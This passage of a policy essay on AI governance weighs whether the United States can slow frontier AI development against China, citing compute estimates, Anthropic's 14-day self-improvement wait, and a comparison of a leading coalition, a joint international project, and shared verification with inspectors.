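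She attributes this to anxiety more than measurement. Public evaluations consistently place Chinese models months behind, but people look elsewhere for hidden advantages. Some point to inputs such as talent, electricity and data, and others to China's commercial success, open-weight models or spread of AI through its economy. In her view, they often mistake a government's ambitions for achievements or treat a few striking examples as typical. Americans will never slow down if they must always get further ahead first.

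Her argument is strong against an undefined threshold but weaker against the worry that the lead is hard to measure. Estimates for a single open model differed by months, and outsiders can't test a secret model. Governments could partly address both concerns by announcing in advance what size of lead, on which private tests, would justify a slowdown.

Parrack thinks the United States can slow down without losing its main advantage, which is in chips. He estimates it has nine times as much AI compute as China. If China used half of its compute for AI research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over for everything else. It could run far more AI systems in its economy and defence even if the models were no better than China's. Slowing down would also give the United States more time to secure its laboratories against theft.

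ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, comparing Chinese developers to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding behind another. They can distil American models, copy proven methods, and buy specialised data months later at lower prices. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would slow down too.

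ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. By this rough calculation, the American laboratories would lose roughly three months of their lead if they gave up half of their research compute. Parrack, however, estimates that a leading American laboratory has only 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. The same conversion then gives a total lead of about six months, and giving up half of the research compute would erase more than half of it.

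ChinaTalk also considers having companies keep developing models but delay their release for safety tests. This would probably preserve the American lead, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from, but it would not slow self-improvement inside the companies. It would also lengthen the period in which a few executives have a model that nobody outside the company can use. Forethought's study treats this kind of exclusive access as a route to a coup.

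Chip controls may also be the wrong way to persuade China to stop. The New Indian Express describes a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that includes a case where the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. In that model, the follower stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it has fewer chips. If the model is right, sharing evidence about accidents with Beijing could do more than tighter export rules, and the incident channel the two governments agreed to create in September may matter more than its modest purpose suggests.

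### From proposals to small delays

On 30 November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

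Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It also delayed pre-training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

The effect of a waiting period depends on how fast development is. If a company needs 120 days to produce each new generation, a 14-day wait reduces the number of generations from about 3 a year to 2.7. If AI shortened the work to 10 days, the company could produce 36 generations a year without a wait, 15 with a 14-day wait and about 4 with a 90-day wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait would therefore slow development slightly today and modestly if AI sped it up that much, when a 90-day wait would slow it sharply. Either wait would work only if the company could not use older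 models to make most of its improvements in the meantime.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the proposed audits and risk reports would be hard for companies to game. He also says that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further with a bill to ban superintelligence. By early December, the most concrete results of the debate were partial access for evaluators and short delays at one company.

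### Three remedies compared

The proposals for reducing these dangers differ mostly in how many developers they leave in place and who controls them. One would have a single coalition, probably the United States and its allies, stay far enough ahead to be careful. Another would replace the separate projects with a joint international one. A third would keep several developers but have inspectors check that they all follow the same limits.

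| Remedy | Racing | Misuse of open models | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading coalition | Falls if the lead grows more than hostility does | Continues unless the follower also stops releasing strong models | Rises, most of all for countries outside the coalition |
| Joint international project | Falls most, if nobody runs a secret rival | Falls most, since one body controls access | Rises most, unless many parties share control |
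| Several developers under shared verification | Falls if inspectors can catch cheating | Depends on agreed rules for releases | Rises least |

A leading coalition would need agreement from the fewest countries, because it does not depend on China's consent. In the racing model, it works by increasing ∆. But a coalition that aims for permanent superiority gives its rival more reason to race or sabotage, and leaves everyone else with little say. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) warns that if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race, other countries will have less influence over its rules. Chinese open models would also keep spreading, because the coalition could not recall them.

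A joint project removes the race because a single team has no competitors. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour merging teams in most situations. Their model of the race leaves out the danger that whoever captured the joint project would control the only frontier AI models. Shared control by many governments would reduce that risk, but it would also slow the project's decisions, including how to respond to a member that had started its own project.

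Shared verification tries to make the race safer without ending competition. In the earlier example, enforcing a minimum safety level of 0.9 for both teams would cut the chance of disaster from 70% to 10%, and A would still win. But B would be strongly tempted to cheat. If it secretly lowered its safety to 0.59, it would win and have a 59% chance of success, whereas it would get nothing by complying. The agreement would last only if inspectors could detect the cheating in time.

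That is harder than counting missiles. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test ban treaty excluded underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much like one answering customers' questions. Counting chips, as MIRI recommends, would be easier, and embedded evaluators could check some of what chip counts miss if companies gave them the access they promised.

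Shared verification does the least of the three to concentrate power, and it could begin with companies and governments that already accept outside evaluators. It would still need a rule for open weights. One option is to let developers release most models freely, but require a delay and tests by several countries for models with the most dangerous abilities. China's proposed export licences would give Beijing the legal power to enforce such a delay on its own developers. They would also let it withhold models from countries it wanted to punish, so the other parties would need a say in when the delay ends.
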